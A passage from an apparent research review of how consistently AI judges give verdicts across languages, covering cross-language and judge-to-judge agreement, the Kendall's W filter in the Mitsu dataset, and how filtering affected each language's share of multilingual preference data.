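Here the judges did score lower in low-resource languages, but the drop varied by language and depended heavily on the judge. Qwen scored 21 points lower in Yoruba than in English, Jev 19 points lower and GPT-6.1 only 4. In Albanian, which the dataset also counts as low-resource, none of the three scored much lower than in English.

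Cross-language agreement follows the same pattern. Across the 22 languages other than English, GPT-6.1's verdict matched its English one 97.8% of the time, Jev's 93.4% and Qwen's 85.7%. Fleiss' kappa across all 23 languages was 0.95, 0.81 and 0.63, respectively. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones only 77.5% of the time in Yoruba, but 96.8% in Albanian.

Most of the changes were for the worse. In the low-resource group, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts went from right in English to wrong in the other language, and only 1.4% went from wrong to right. Jev's new errors were mainly accepting wrong answers, while Qwen's were mainly rejecting right ones. Neither kind of error necessarily reduces agreement within the language, since a judge can make the same error every time.

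Other parallel data suggest the same pattern. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between two answers to exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B performed close to chance. The researchers averaged the results over both answer orders and did not report how often the two verdicts matched. If these two models guessed independently in each order, a filter that required matching verdicts would discard about half of the Swahili and Yoruba pairs. It would discard fewer if the models repeated their mistakes in both orders.

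Results are more mixed when each language is tested with separate material. When Liu and colleagues asked the judges to spot made-up claims in summaries, all three did better in Swahili than in English. Jev scored 87.4% in Swahili and 79.6% in English. The best explanation is probably that judges are weaker in many low-resource languages when the task is equally hard, but that differences in difficulty can hide or reverse the effect. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that each judge's accuracy at choosing between two answers varied little across languages, which is some evidence against lower accuracy in every low-resource language.

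### Repeated and missing verdicts

There is even less evidence on repeat agreement. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) ran five judges three times each on illustrated stories about five African communities, including the Hausa and the Luo. However, the stories were in English or Portuguese, so the results concern the judges' knowledge of a culture, not their ability to read its language.

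A repeat filter may not remove much in any language. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) had a judge assess the same item several times in one language and took the majority verdict. This performed about as well as asking once, which the researchers attribute to repeated samples from one model being too alike to add information. Like Yin, many developers also run judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The judge then almost always repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, however well it handles the language.

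In a more demanding check, Mikhailov and colleagues gave the judges three differently worded versions of the instructions and compared their scores under the best and worst versions. They scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each possible verdict equal weight. The gap was 1.0–1.5 points in English, Spanish and Norwegian, 1.8–3.0 in Yoruba, Hindi and French, and 4.2 in Urdu. The judges' scores were therefore less stable in Yoruba than in English, but their stability was similar in Yoruba and French.

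In Yoruba, between 23% and 26% of the verdicts that the judges should have returned were invalid, the highest share of any language under all three sets of instructions. A filter that needs two matching verdicts can't keep a pair if either verdict is invalid. If a quarter of verdicts are invalid and the failures are independent, only 56% of pairs will have two valid verdicts. If the same pairs fail every time, 75% will. A pipeline could therefore lose a large share of its Yoruba data before it checked for agreement. The size of the loss would depend on the judge and on whether developers retry failed calls.

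### How much the choice of judge matters

On the evidence so far, the choice of judge affects order agreement at least as much as the language does. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with GPT-6.1 raised order agreement by 18 points on the same MENLO pairs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the most and least consistent judges were 29 points apart on the same summaries. The gaps between languages were smaller. KC found a 15-point gap between English and Swahili with one weak judge, and Yin found an average gap of 3 points between English and Chinese. Shi and colleagues also found that position bias varied significantly between judges and between tasks.

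A much larger study of scores supports this ranking. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected more than a million scores from four open judges in 27 languages, mostly for human-written reference answers. The judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, the language for 4.3%, and the language's resource group for only 0.7%. For translation, the language accounted for 32.5% and the judge for 0.6%, largely because of a dataset of machine translations whose real quality differed between languages. Without that dataset, the figures were 3.0% and 4.8%. These percentages describe variation in scores, not how often judges contradicted themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about filters.

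The choice of judge matters most in the hardest languages. On the answer-checking test, GPT-6.1 was 7 points more accurate than Qwen in English and 24 points more accurate in Yoruba. Translating the judge's instructions can also have opposite effects on different judges. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions into Yoruba, the average score on a five-point scale fell by 2.16 with Aya Expanse as the judge and rose by 0.76 with Gemma 3. A developer who picks a judge by its consistency in English could therefore choose one that does much worse in Yoruba, and pass over one that looks only slightly better in English but still does well in Yoruba.

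We still lack order agreement figures for a strong judge in individual low-resource languages. Liu and colleagues calculated order agreement within each of the 47 varieties before averaging, so publishing those figures would largely fill the gap for Swahili, Nepali, Marathi and Gujarati. It wouldn't help with Yoruba and Burmese, where the judges struggled most with answer checking, because they aren't among the 47.

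## Do AI judges give the same verdict on the same content in every language?

Many AI judges change their verdict when the same content appears in another language, and this tends to happen most in low-resource languages. But the statistic researchers usually report overstates how bad the disagreement would be for a filter. Newer judges are also much more consistent, and GPT-6.1 reached a cross-language kappa of 0.95.

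Different filters depend on different kinds of agreement:

- **Agreement across languages** determines how much data survives a filter that compares verdicts on translated copies of the same item.
- **Agreement between judges** determines how much survives a filter that requires a panel of judges to agree.
- **Agreement between judges and people** removes no data unless people check the labels. It affects how many of the kept labels are right.

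A filter that swaps the answers or repeats the comparison within one language doesn't use any of these directly.

### A kappa of about 0.3

Fu and Liu gave the same material in different languages to five judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use. The material covered five tasks (question answering, maths, translation, summarising and dialogue) and 25 languages, though no task included all 25. The judges either called each answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5.

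Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but their individual results average only 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

Consistency across languages showed no steady trend with model size in versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on translation the 14-billion version did better than the largest. Aya's multilingual training didn't clearly help either. The model's kappa for correct-or-incorrect verdicts averaged 0.27, the same as Qwen's and below GPT-4o's 0.34. This is a weak test of multilingual training, because Aya is less than half the size of the Qwen model and differs from it in many other ways.

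### Why kappa exaggerates the data loss

A filter could still keep most of the data when kappa is 0.3. Every answer in the study was the dataset's own reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct". A good judge will give that verdict almost every time, in every language. Two sets of such verdicts would almost always match by chance, and the few mismatches can push kappa close to zero.

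For example, GPT-3.5 called 97.67% of the question-answering items correct, with a kappa of only 0.14. We can work backwards from these figures to find how often its verdicts matched in two languages:

chance agreement = 0.9767² + 0.0233² ≈ 0.954

observed agreement = 0.954 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.954) ≈ 0.96

A filter that required matching verdicts in two languages would lose only about 4% of the items. On average, 2.33% of the verdicts in each language were wrong, so at most about 26% of items (11 × 2.33%) could have a wrong verdict in at least one of the task's 11 languages. A filter that required the verdicts in all 11 languages to match would therefore keep at least 74% of the items.

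The same calculation for other judges and tasks shows how poorly kappa tracks the loss:

| Judge and task | Answers called correct | Kappa | Verdicts that match in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, question answering | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, question answering | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
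| Llama-3.3-70B, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

Across all 25 combinations of judge and task, verdicts in two languages matched 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries had the highest kappa in the study, but a consistency filter would discard about five times as many of them as of GPT-3.5's verdicts on question answering. Mehrabi and colleagues also found that kappa and raw agreement can diverge. In their data, kappa fell toward zero despite substantial raw agreement, which they attribute to the skewed scores.

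The raw figures are also limited because real preference data contains both good and bad answers, and Fu and Liu didn't test whether judges reject the same bad answers in every language.

### Less agreement in low-resource languages

Fu and Liu also compared each language's verdicts with the English ones. On question answering, kappa was between 0.30 and 0.61 for Spanish and German. On maths, Llama's kappa for Telugu was 0.002, so its Telugu and English verdicts matched about as often as they would by chance. The low kappa probably isn't due to Llama giving nearly every answer the same verdict, because it called only 64% of the maths answers correct overall. If it called 64% correct in both languages, the verdicts would match on about 54% of items, and a filter that compared Telugu with English would discard nearly half the Telugu data.

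*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on good and bad answers in 122 languages. The good answers were reading-comprehension exercises that people had translated into every language. The researchers made the bad ones by combining passages, questions and answer choices from different exercises, so they no longer made sense together. The combinations were the same in every language.

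In languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, judges tended to score good answers lower and bad answers higher, which narrowed the gap between them. One judge, Prometheus2-8x7B, gave an intact exercise 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, with the explanation that the question was unrelated to the passage. It gave a scrambled exercise 1 in English but 5 in Amharic.

Son and colleagues summarise the narrowing with an index that divides each language's score gap by the largest gap in any language, then averages the results. A judge with the same gap in every language would get 1. Proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models generally did not exceed 0.6.

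This also affects order and repeat filters, because a judge is more likely to reverse its verdict when it measures a smaller gap between the two responses. Suppose the gap is twice the judge's noise in its best language, and its errors are independent. Requiring two matching verdicts then keeps 96% of the pairs. In a language where the judge measures only 60% of that gap, with the same noise, the filter keeps 80%. The real difference in quality is the same in both languages, so the extra loss comes entirely from the judge.

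### What a filter can do when languages disagree

Resck and colleagues, who built preference data from models' own answers, found less agreement across lower-resource languages. For Qwen2.5-3B, kappa was 0.46 across English, Chinese and Spanish, and 0.27 across Indonesian, Persian, Korean, Arabic and Greek. For Gemma-2-27B, the difference was smaller, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.57 respectively.

The consensus rule can't shrink the data for just one language, but it can change which answer the model learns to prefer. If the Persian answer differs from the consensus, it becomes the rejected answer in the Persian pair. A language whose answers often differ from the consensus would keep its share of the data, but many of its labels would come from other languages. A developer may want this for factual questions, but it's more of a concern when the disagreement reflects a real cultural difference.

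Disagreement can also help a judge correct itself. *When Languages Disagree* describes a method in which a judge translates an item into several languages and gives a verdict and reasons in each. If too few of the verdicts match, the judge receives all the verdicts and reasons and tries again, for up to three rounds. The researchers used four languages and required 80% of the language pairs to match, so a single dissenting verdict is enough to trigger another round.

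Accuracy on a test of causal reasoning rose from 58.6% to 63.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 82.8% to 85.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 85.5% to 88.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Qwen's gains were larger in mid-resource languages and in low-resource languages such as Quechua and Haitian Creole than in Italian and Chinese.

Taking a majority vote across languages worked much less well, lowering Qwen's accuracy on the same test to 49.0%, about the level of guessing. Qwen often gave the right verdict in at least one language, but the majority verdict was often wrong. A filter that uses the majority verdict as the label could therefore make the labels worse, at least with a weak judge.

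More agreement didn't always mean more accuracy either. Beyond three rounds, Qwen's verdicts kept becoming more consistent across languages while its accuracy declined.

The kappas in this study are hard to interpret. On a test of story understanding, GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.29. Half the proposed answers were correct and half incorrect, so a judge that accurate must give matching verdicts at least 89% of the time, which implies a kappa of about 0.78 or more. The researchers may have measured agreement on whether each verdict was right. Since nearly all the verdicts were right, that skew could make kappa low even when agreement was high.

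### Agreement between judges

Mehrabi and colleagues compared judges less directly. Their 1.07 million scores came from four judges and nine prompting strategies, such as asking the judge to reason step by step or translating its instructions. For each judge, they ranked the strategies by average score. They then measured the correlation between the judges' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

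| Language group | Translation | Summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (such as English and French) | 0.46 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Mid-resource (Catalan, Persian and Arabic) | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Low-mid-resource (Hausa and Swahili) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Low-resource (such as Yoruba and Amharic) | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

For translation, the correlation fell from 0.46 in the high-resource group to 0.04 in the low-resource group. The decline wasn't steady, however, since the correlations for Hausa and Swahili were almost as high as those for the high-resource languages and much higher than those for Catalan, Persian and Arabic. The translation rankings contained only seven strategies, so small changes in average scores could alter the correlations substantially. For summaries and question answering, the judges didn't agree on the rankings even in high-resource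 languages.

These results suggest that a prompt that works well for one judge may not work well for another. A developer who gives a whole panel the same prompt could weaken one of the judges, and a filter that needs a unanimous verdict would then lose data. We can't tell from these results how much data a panel filter would remove, because two judges could rank the strategies in opposite orders and still prefer the same answer in every pair.

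We can get a more direct estimate from the answer-checking test by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-6.1, Jev and Qwen3.8-27B decided whether proposed answers were correct. The judges' accuracies limit how often they can agree. In Yoruba, GPT-6.1 was right 93.1% of the time and Qwen 68.8%, so they must have disagreed on at least 24% of the items. The three judges' error rates add up to 63%, so all three must have been right on at least 37%.

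A filter that required all three judges to agree would therefore keep between 37% and 76% of the Yoruba items, compared with 81% to 93% of the English items. It would remove more Yoruba than English however much the judges' errors overlapped. The Albanian range, 77% to 91%, overlaps with the English one. These figures are for single answers rather than preference pairs, but they are good evidence that a unanimous panel could remove much more data in some low-resource languages than in English.

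A majority vote avoids that loss, because three judges choosing between two verdicts always produce a majority. When Fu and Liu tried this with their three open models, the vote usually had a higher kappa across languages than the least consistent judge. But it beat the most consistent judge on only two of the five tasks with correct-or-incorrect verdicts. Voting therefore helps a developer who doesn't know which judge is least consistent, but choosing a good judge may work just as well.

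### Agreement with people

Judges can agree on a wrong label, so checking the kept labels requires human verdicts in each language.

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 90,000 human judgments in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, half of them about local culture, and 30 models supplied the answers. Three people and GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers and scored answers individually. The table shows the kappas, which measure agreement between raters.

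| Task | Between people | Between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers, all questions | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Comparing two answers, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring one answer, all questions | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Scoring one answer, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |

When comparing answers, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. This slightly overstates how close GPT-4 came, because the researchers compared it with the combined human verdict, which is less noisy than one person's. GPT-4 agreed with people much less when it scored single answers.

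GPT-4 agreed very little with people when comparing answers in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and when scoring answers in Bengali and Odia. When scoring, people agreed with each other about equally well in all ten languages, so the low agreement in Bengali and Odia probably reflects GPT-4's weaknesses rather than unusually ambiguous answers. Resource level doesn't fully explain the pattern. Bengali has more text online than Kannada, but on Kannada comparisons GPT-4 agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

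A consistency filter would not have caught most of these errors. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of the comparisons with the answers swapped, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict over 90% of the time on average. They also reported this rate by language, which few other studies have done. GPT-4 also picked a winner too often. When people judged that both answers contained made-up information, GPT-4 still preferred one of them 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. A consistency filter based on swapping the answers would keep many of those pairs, even though neither answer is a good example to learn from.

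Son and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the subject as well as the language. They tested 12 judges and reward models on nearly 5,000 pairs of answers in 18 languages. In each pair, one answer was either correct or the one people had preferred. Average accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on questions about language, such as which words rhyme, and 18.4% lower on safety.

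Judges did better on maths in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues think this is because the wrong solutions, which came from a Qwen model, were more obviously wrong in those languages but convincing in English. This supports the idea that a wider gap in quality between answers can make up for a weaker judge.

The safety pairs also show that a judge can be consistently wrong. GPT-3.5 preferred the safe answer only 8% of the time. Even if its errors were independent, a filter that keeps only pairs with the same verdict in both answer orders would keep about 86% of them, nearly all with the wrong label.

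People can agree closely across many languages if they have clear instructions. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) screened their raters and gave them detailed criteria for each score. Agreement averaged 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha across 47 language varieties, though this isn't directly comparable with the kappas for Indian languages. AI judges without special training did worse. When they scored two answers side by side, their scores implied the same win, loss or tie as the human ratings only 50–59% of the time.

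Whitehouse and colleagues then trained a small judge, Qwen3-4B, on the human ratings. Its accuracy ranged from 37.9% in Bengali to 82.1% in Turkish and did not closely follow the language's resource level. But each language variety had only about 38 test pairs. If the judge's true accuracy were 60% in every variety, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 35 points, so much of the 44-point range could be noise.

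The prompt can also affect how closely judges agree with people. Mehrabi and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings of translations involving 11 African languages. When the instructions were in the language of the translation, the correlation was 0.46 for Gemma 3 and 0.22 for Aya. When the prompt told the judges to act as professional translators, the correlations for all four judges were between 0.37 and 0.42.

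### Which languages researchers have checked

Most of this evidence comes from a small part of the research on AI judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* narrowed its 650 papers to 49 by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "multilingual" and "low-resource", then to 33 by hand. The search would have missed papers that named a particular language without using any of the search terms, so 33 is probably an undercount.

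Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, though not always one where the judge was likely to struggle. One paper built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, including three that used judges in low-resource languages. One of these three used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and cited earlier work on its multilingual ability instead of testing it.

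Only one paper combined verdicts from several judges, and fifteen relied on a single family of models. Language coverage was also uneven. Of the eight papers in which at least half the languages were low-resource, six focused mainly on South Asia. Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba were the only sub-Saharan African languages in any of the 33 papers, and no paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

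## What have published multilingual preference datasets kept in each language?

Published counts differ on whether filtering removes more data in English or in other languages. In Mitsu, Devine's 62-language dataset, the consistency filter kept a smaller share of English prompts than of prompts in most other languages. It also removed several languages entirely, but these had so few prompts that a random cut would have removed nearly as many languages. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter filter, which seems to have removed more data in other languages than in English.

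### Twelve languages lost before the consistency check

Devine started with Tagengo, a collection of 76,338 prompts that people had typed into chatbots in 74 languages. He took 100 prompts from each language, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 2,996. Seven models answered each prompt: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two Command R models, two Qwen 1.5 models and Starling 7B.

He discarded any answer that a model hadn't finished within 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which left 2,762 prompts with all seven answers. He then dropped 48 of these prompts because GPT-4 failed to return five readable rankings for them. The remaining 2,714 prompts covered 62 languages.

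So 12 languages seem to have disappeared before the consistency filter ran, more than the eight lost when Devine kept the most consistent half of the prompts. He doesn't explain this loss, and his counts by language begin with the 2,714. The length limit may have caused much of it. Models tend to split text in low-resource languages into more tokens than the same text in English, so an answer of the same length can hit the limit sooner.

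### How Kendall's W measures consistency

Devine measured how well the five rankings of each prompt's answers matched with a statistic called Kendall's W. To calculate it, number the answers in each ranking from 1 (best) downwards and add up the ranks that each answer received. If the rankings agree, these totals are far apart. If the rankings conflict, the totals are close together. For m rankings of n answers:

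W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each answer's total and the average total. W is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when the totals are equal.

In the workshop version of the paper, Devine illustrates this with four answers to the question about the capital of France. All four say Paris in different words, and the three rankings conflict:

| Answer | First ranking | Second ranking | Third ranking | Total |
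|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The average total is 7.5, so S is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. W is then 60/540, or 0.11, so the filter would discard this prompt.

Devine's other example asks for the world's population in 2023. All three rankings put "8 billion" first and "1 thousand" last, and only the middle two answers change places. The totals are 3, 7, 8 and 12, which gives a W of 0.91. (The paper's figure shows 0.644, which appears to be a mistake.)

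Five random rankings of seven answers have an average W of 0.2. W measures agreement on the order of all seven answers, but the preference pair uses only the best and the worst. If GPT-4 picked the same best and worst answers every time and ordered the other five at random, W would average only about 0.71, even though the preference pair never changed. Devine suggests that comparing just the top and bottom answers might be simpler and work better.

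### What each cut kept

Devine's 75%, 50% and 25% cuts each used one threshold for all languages, so a prompt in Greek had to reach the same W as one in English. He published the number of prompts left in every language after each cut, which lets us calculate the retention rates.

| Language | All prompts | Kept in the half cut | Kept in the quarter cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 42 (43%) | 16 (16%) |
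| Chinese | 95 | 41 (43%) | 15 (16%) |
| French | 94 | 39 (41%) | 12 (13%) |
| Spanish | 94 | 27 (29%) | 14 (15%) |
| Catalan | 69 | 22 (32%) | 11 (16%) |
| Japanese | 90 | 51 (57%) | 22 (24%) |
| Thai | 69 | 42 (61%) | 29 (42%) |
| Vietnamese | 86 | 56 (65%) | 39 (45%) |
| Greek | 78 | 57 (73%) | 32 (41%) |
| 31 languages with 15 prompts or fewer | 161 | 99 (61%) | 53 (33%) |
| All 62 languages | 2,714 | 1,350 (50%) | 674 (25%) |

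English kept a smaller share in the half cut than 19 of the 28 other languages with at least 50 prompts. If the filter mainly removed languages with little data, English would be near the top of this table. The margin of error is about 10 points for both English and Greek, so the 30-point gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 31 languages with the fewest prompts also did better than English. Their share of the dataset rose from 5.9% to 7.3% in the half cut and 7.9% in the quarter cut, while English fell from 3.6% to 3.1% and then 2.4%.

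The 61% figure for the small group needs some care, because a language with few prompts in Mitsu doesn't always have little text online. Six of the 31 languages (Slovak, Latvian, Estonian, Croatian, Slovenian and Lithuanian) are official languages of the European Union, and together they kept 51 of their 67 prompts in the half cut, or 76%. The other 25 kept 48 of 94, or 51%, which is about the average for the whole dataset. That is still higher than the English rate, but with so few prompts the difference could be chance. There is therefore good evidence that the filter didn't single out small languages, but only weak evidence that it favoured the ones with the least text.

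Mitsu also has no prompts in Swahili, Yoruba, Telugu or Burmese, where other studies found that some judges were much less accurate. It has only one prompt in Amharic.

### Languages that disappeared

Filtering to 75% of the data removed every example in Luxembourgish, Marathi, Sanskrit, Urdu and Uzbek. Filtering to half also removed Afrikaans, Breton and Waray, a language of the Philippines. Filtering to a quarter removed five more languages (Belarusian, Macedonian, Tamil, Uyghur and Yiddish), leaving 49 of the 62.

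None of the 13 had more than four prompts, and they had 19 between them. Any cut this deep would remove some languages of that size. A random half cut has about a 50% chance of removing a language with one prompt and a 25% chance of removing one with two. Adding up these chances for all 62 languages gives the number that a random cut would remove on average:

| Cut | Languages removed by the filter | Average for a random cut |
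|---|---|---|
| Most consistent 75% | 5 | 3 |
| Most consistent 50% | 8 | 7 |
| Most consistent 25% | 13 | 13 |

Chance could easily produce the small excesses in the first two rows. The 20 languages with four prompts or fewer kept 21 of their 39 prompts in the half cut, a slightly larger share than the average language kept. They disappeared because they had so little data, not because GPT-4 ranked their answers less consistently.

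Losing a single Urdu prompt probably makes almost no difference to a model. The bigger problem is that Mitsu had only one Urdu prompt to begin with. But a developer who trains on the quarter cut and describes the data as covering 62 languages would be wrong about 13 of them.

### Why English lost more than Greek

One explanation is that the seven answers differed more in quality in Greek than in English, which would make them easier to rank even for a judge that is weaker in Greek, as the gap-to-noise model predicts. The seven models ranged from GPT-4 to the small Starling 7B. Starling 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the vast majority of the rejected answers. Some models may have written poor Greek or Thai, or replied in English, and Devine told GPT-4, the judge, to consider whether an answer was fluent in the language the user would expect.

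Kendall's W is especially sensitive to a split of this kind. Suppose four models write good Greek and three write bad Greek, and GPT-4 always ranks the four above the three but orders the answers within each group at random. W would average about 0.8, compared with 0.2 for random rankings. The resulting pair would still be useful because it would contrast a good Greek answer with a bad one.

The pattern in the larger languages fits this explanation. The half cut kept 29–37% of prompts in Spanish, Catalan, Portuguese and Italian, which most of the models probably handled well, and 61–73% in Greek, Finnish, Vietnamese, Hebrew and Thai. But Devine reports how each model ranked only for all languages combined, so the explanation remains untested. A direct test would check whether the models' average ranks are further apart in Greek than in Spanish.

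The prompts may also have differed between languages, because they came from real users and nobody matched them. If Vietnamese users mostly asked factual questions and Spanish users mostly asked for stories, GPT-4 would probably rank the Vietnamese answers more consistently. The length limit could add to this effect. If it removed more of the long answers in Greek and Thai, the remaining prompts in those languages would have short answers, which may be easier to rank. Devine doesn't break the prompts down by task, so this is untested too.

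GPT-4 may also have been consistent but wrong, perhaps because it ranked fluent answers or its own too highly. On a scale from 5 to 35, GPT-4 gave its own answers an average of 26.8 points over the five rankings, compared with 21.5 for the next-best model. GPT-4 may well have been the best of the seven, but nobody has compared its rankings with human ones in each language, so we don't know how many of the 57 remaining Greek labels are right.

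Some evidence from another task suggests that agreement among AI verdicts is a useful but limited sign of accuracy. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone (2026)* compared AI verdicts on grammar corrections with the human consensus. Unanimous (3–0) verdicts matched it in 24 of 31 cases (77%), and split (2–1) verdicts matched it in 11 of 19 (58%). With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, and almost a quarter of the unanimous verdicts still differed from the human consensus.

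The difference in answer quality seems the most likely of these explanations, because it accounts for both the high rates in Greek and Thai and the low rates in Spanish and Italian. More than one explanation could be true.

### Did the filtered data train a better model?

Devine trained Suzume, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model based on Llama 3, on each version of Mitsu. He used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a method similar to DPO.

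He then ran two tests. The first, MT-Bench, has 80 chat questions, and GPT-4-Turbo scored the answers out of 10 in six languages. The second, Belebele, is a multiple-choice reading test, which he ran in 12 languages. The table shows the average scores.

| Training data | Prompts | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Belebele (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0 | 7.42 | 66.4 |
| All of Mitsu | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5 |
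| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2 |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2 |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9 |
| A random 50% | about 1,357 | 7.47 | not reported |

The random half is the most useful comparison because it separates the effect of choosing consistent prompts from the effect of using fewer prompts. The model trained on the consistent half scored higher in all six languages, with gains from 0.26 points in English to 0.67 in German. The random half scored 0.24 points lower than the full dataset on average. Using less data therefore seems to have lowered scores, but choosing the consistent half more than offset the loss.

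GPT-4's rankings also seem to reflect more than a preference for particular models. When Devine always used GPT-4's answer as the better one and GPT-3.5's as the worse one, the average MT-Bench score was 7.57, below the 7.71 from training on all the rankings.

English did best with the quarter cut, scoring 8.22 with only 16 English prompts, compared with 7.98 with all 97, so a language's own prompts didn't determine its score. The model may have already known English well, or it may have learned from prompts in other languages. The same may not happen in Amharic.

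These differences are small, and Devine reports only one score per model and language, so some could be noise. GPT-4 ranked the training data, and a version of it also judged the test. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly, a risk Devine acknowledges.

The Belebele scores are harder to interpret because training on the half cut gave a lower score than training on either the 75% cut or the quarter cut, so neither the amount nor the consistency of the data can fully explain the results. In Azerbaijani, the score was 52.3% with the 75% cut and 37.6% with the full dataset. The 75% cut kept all four Azerbaijani prompts, so the difference must come from the data in other languages or from chance in training.

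Neither test shows whether filtering harms chat in small languages. All six MT-Bench languages had at least 90 prompts in Mitsu. Belebele includes Bangla, Croatian and Azerbaijani, but it measures reading comprehension, not the quality of a model's chat answers. Devine didn't test any of the 13 languages that disappeared.

### Two datasets with human labels

In other datasets, people make the judgments. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those ratings were more than 2 points apart or if anyone had called both answers invalid.

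This left 40,476 pairs, 8,063 of them in 13 languages other than English. Chinese made up 30.2% of the non-English pairs, and Indonesian had the smallest share at 2.1%, or about 170 pairs. These shares roughly follow the languages' shares in ShareGPT, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that supplied the prompts. Swahili is therefore absent because of the choice of prompts, not the filter.

Wang and colleagues don't say how many pairs the filter removed when they describe it. The public data can't be used to work out the number, because it contains only the 40,476 pairs that the filter kept. NVIDIA's page for the dataset also lists at most three individual ratings per pair, so outsiders can't see the ratings that the filter discarded.

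Agreement between raters was 0.857 for the non-English pairs and 0.894–0.897 for the three English groups, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more. The filter had already removed the worst disagreements, so the gap may have been different before filtering.

Lower agreement may not have led to lower retention here, because the filter measures how far apart the ratings are, not whether people preferred the same answer. It keeps a pair rated −1, 1 and 1, even though the three raters disagree about which answer is better, but drops a pair rated −3, 1 and 1 because those ratings are 4 points apart. The non-English ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, which would have helped those pairs pass.

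Many of them would then have dropped out at the next step. Wang and colleagues round the average of the three ratings and don't train reward models on pairs that round to zero, such as the one rated −1, 1 and 1. Because mild ratings were more common in the non-English data, this rule probably removed a larger share of it than of the English data. A different company supplied the non-English raters and may have trained them to give milder ratings, so the languages themselves may not be the reason.

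Whitehouse and colleagues built MENLO, a dataset of 6,423 pairs, by screening the raters instead of the pairs and taking a majority vote. They describe no step that removes pairs because raters disagreed. Each of the 47 language varieties has roughly 137 pairs.

They also report that agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was highest for Swahili and Gujarati (0.85) and lowest for Russian, Czech and European Spanish (0.79). Raters given the same instructions were therefore at least as consistent in Swahili and Gujarati, both lower-resource languages, as in the others, so a filter based on human agreement would probably not have removed a larger share of their data.

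Better instructions can also raise agreement without discarding any data. In a five-language pilot on whether answers suited the local culture, 75% of the ratings of the same answer were within one point of each other. After Whitehouse and colleagues improved the prompts and guidelines, this rose to 84% in the same languages. Agreement rose from 74% to 92% in Hindi and from 75% to 84% in Bengali, but fell from 79% to 71% in Italian.

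Researchers can still lose data when they turn MENLO's ratings into preferences. Liu and colleagues dropped pairs whose answers had equal ratings, which removed about 1,160 of the 6,423 pairs (18%), allowing for those they set aside for other reasons. They don't report how many ties came from each of the 47 language varieties. If ties are more common in some languages, as they were in other human comparisons, dropping them would skew the data even though every rater had been consistent.

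### A stricter filter in mR3

Anugraha and colleagues built mR3 to train multilingual judges. They collected more than 3 million items in 125 languages from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, votes by chatbot users and PolyGuardMix, a multilingual safety dataset. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged each item in three settings:

- with instructions and reasoning in English
- with instructions in the item's language and reasoning in English
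- with both in the item's language.

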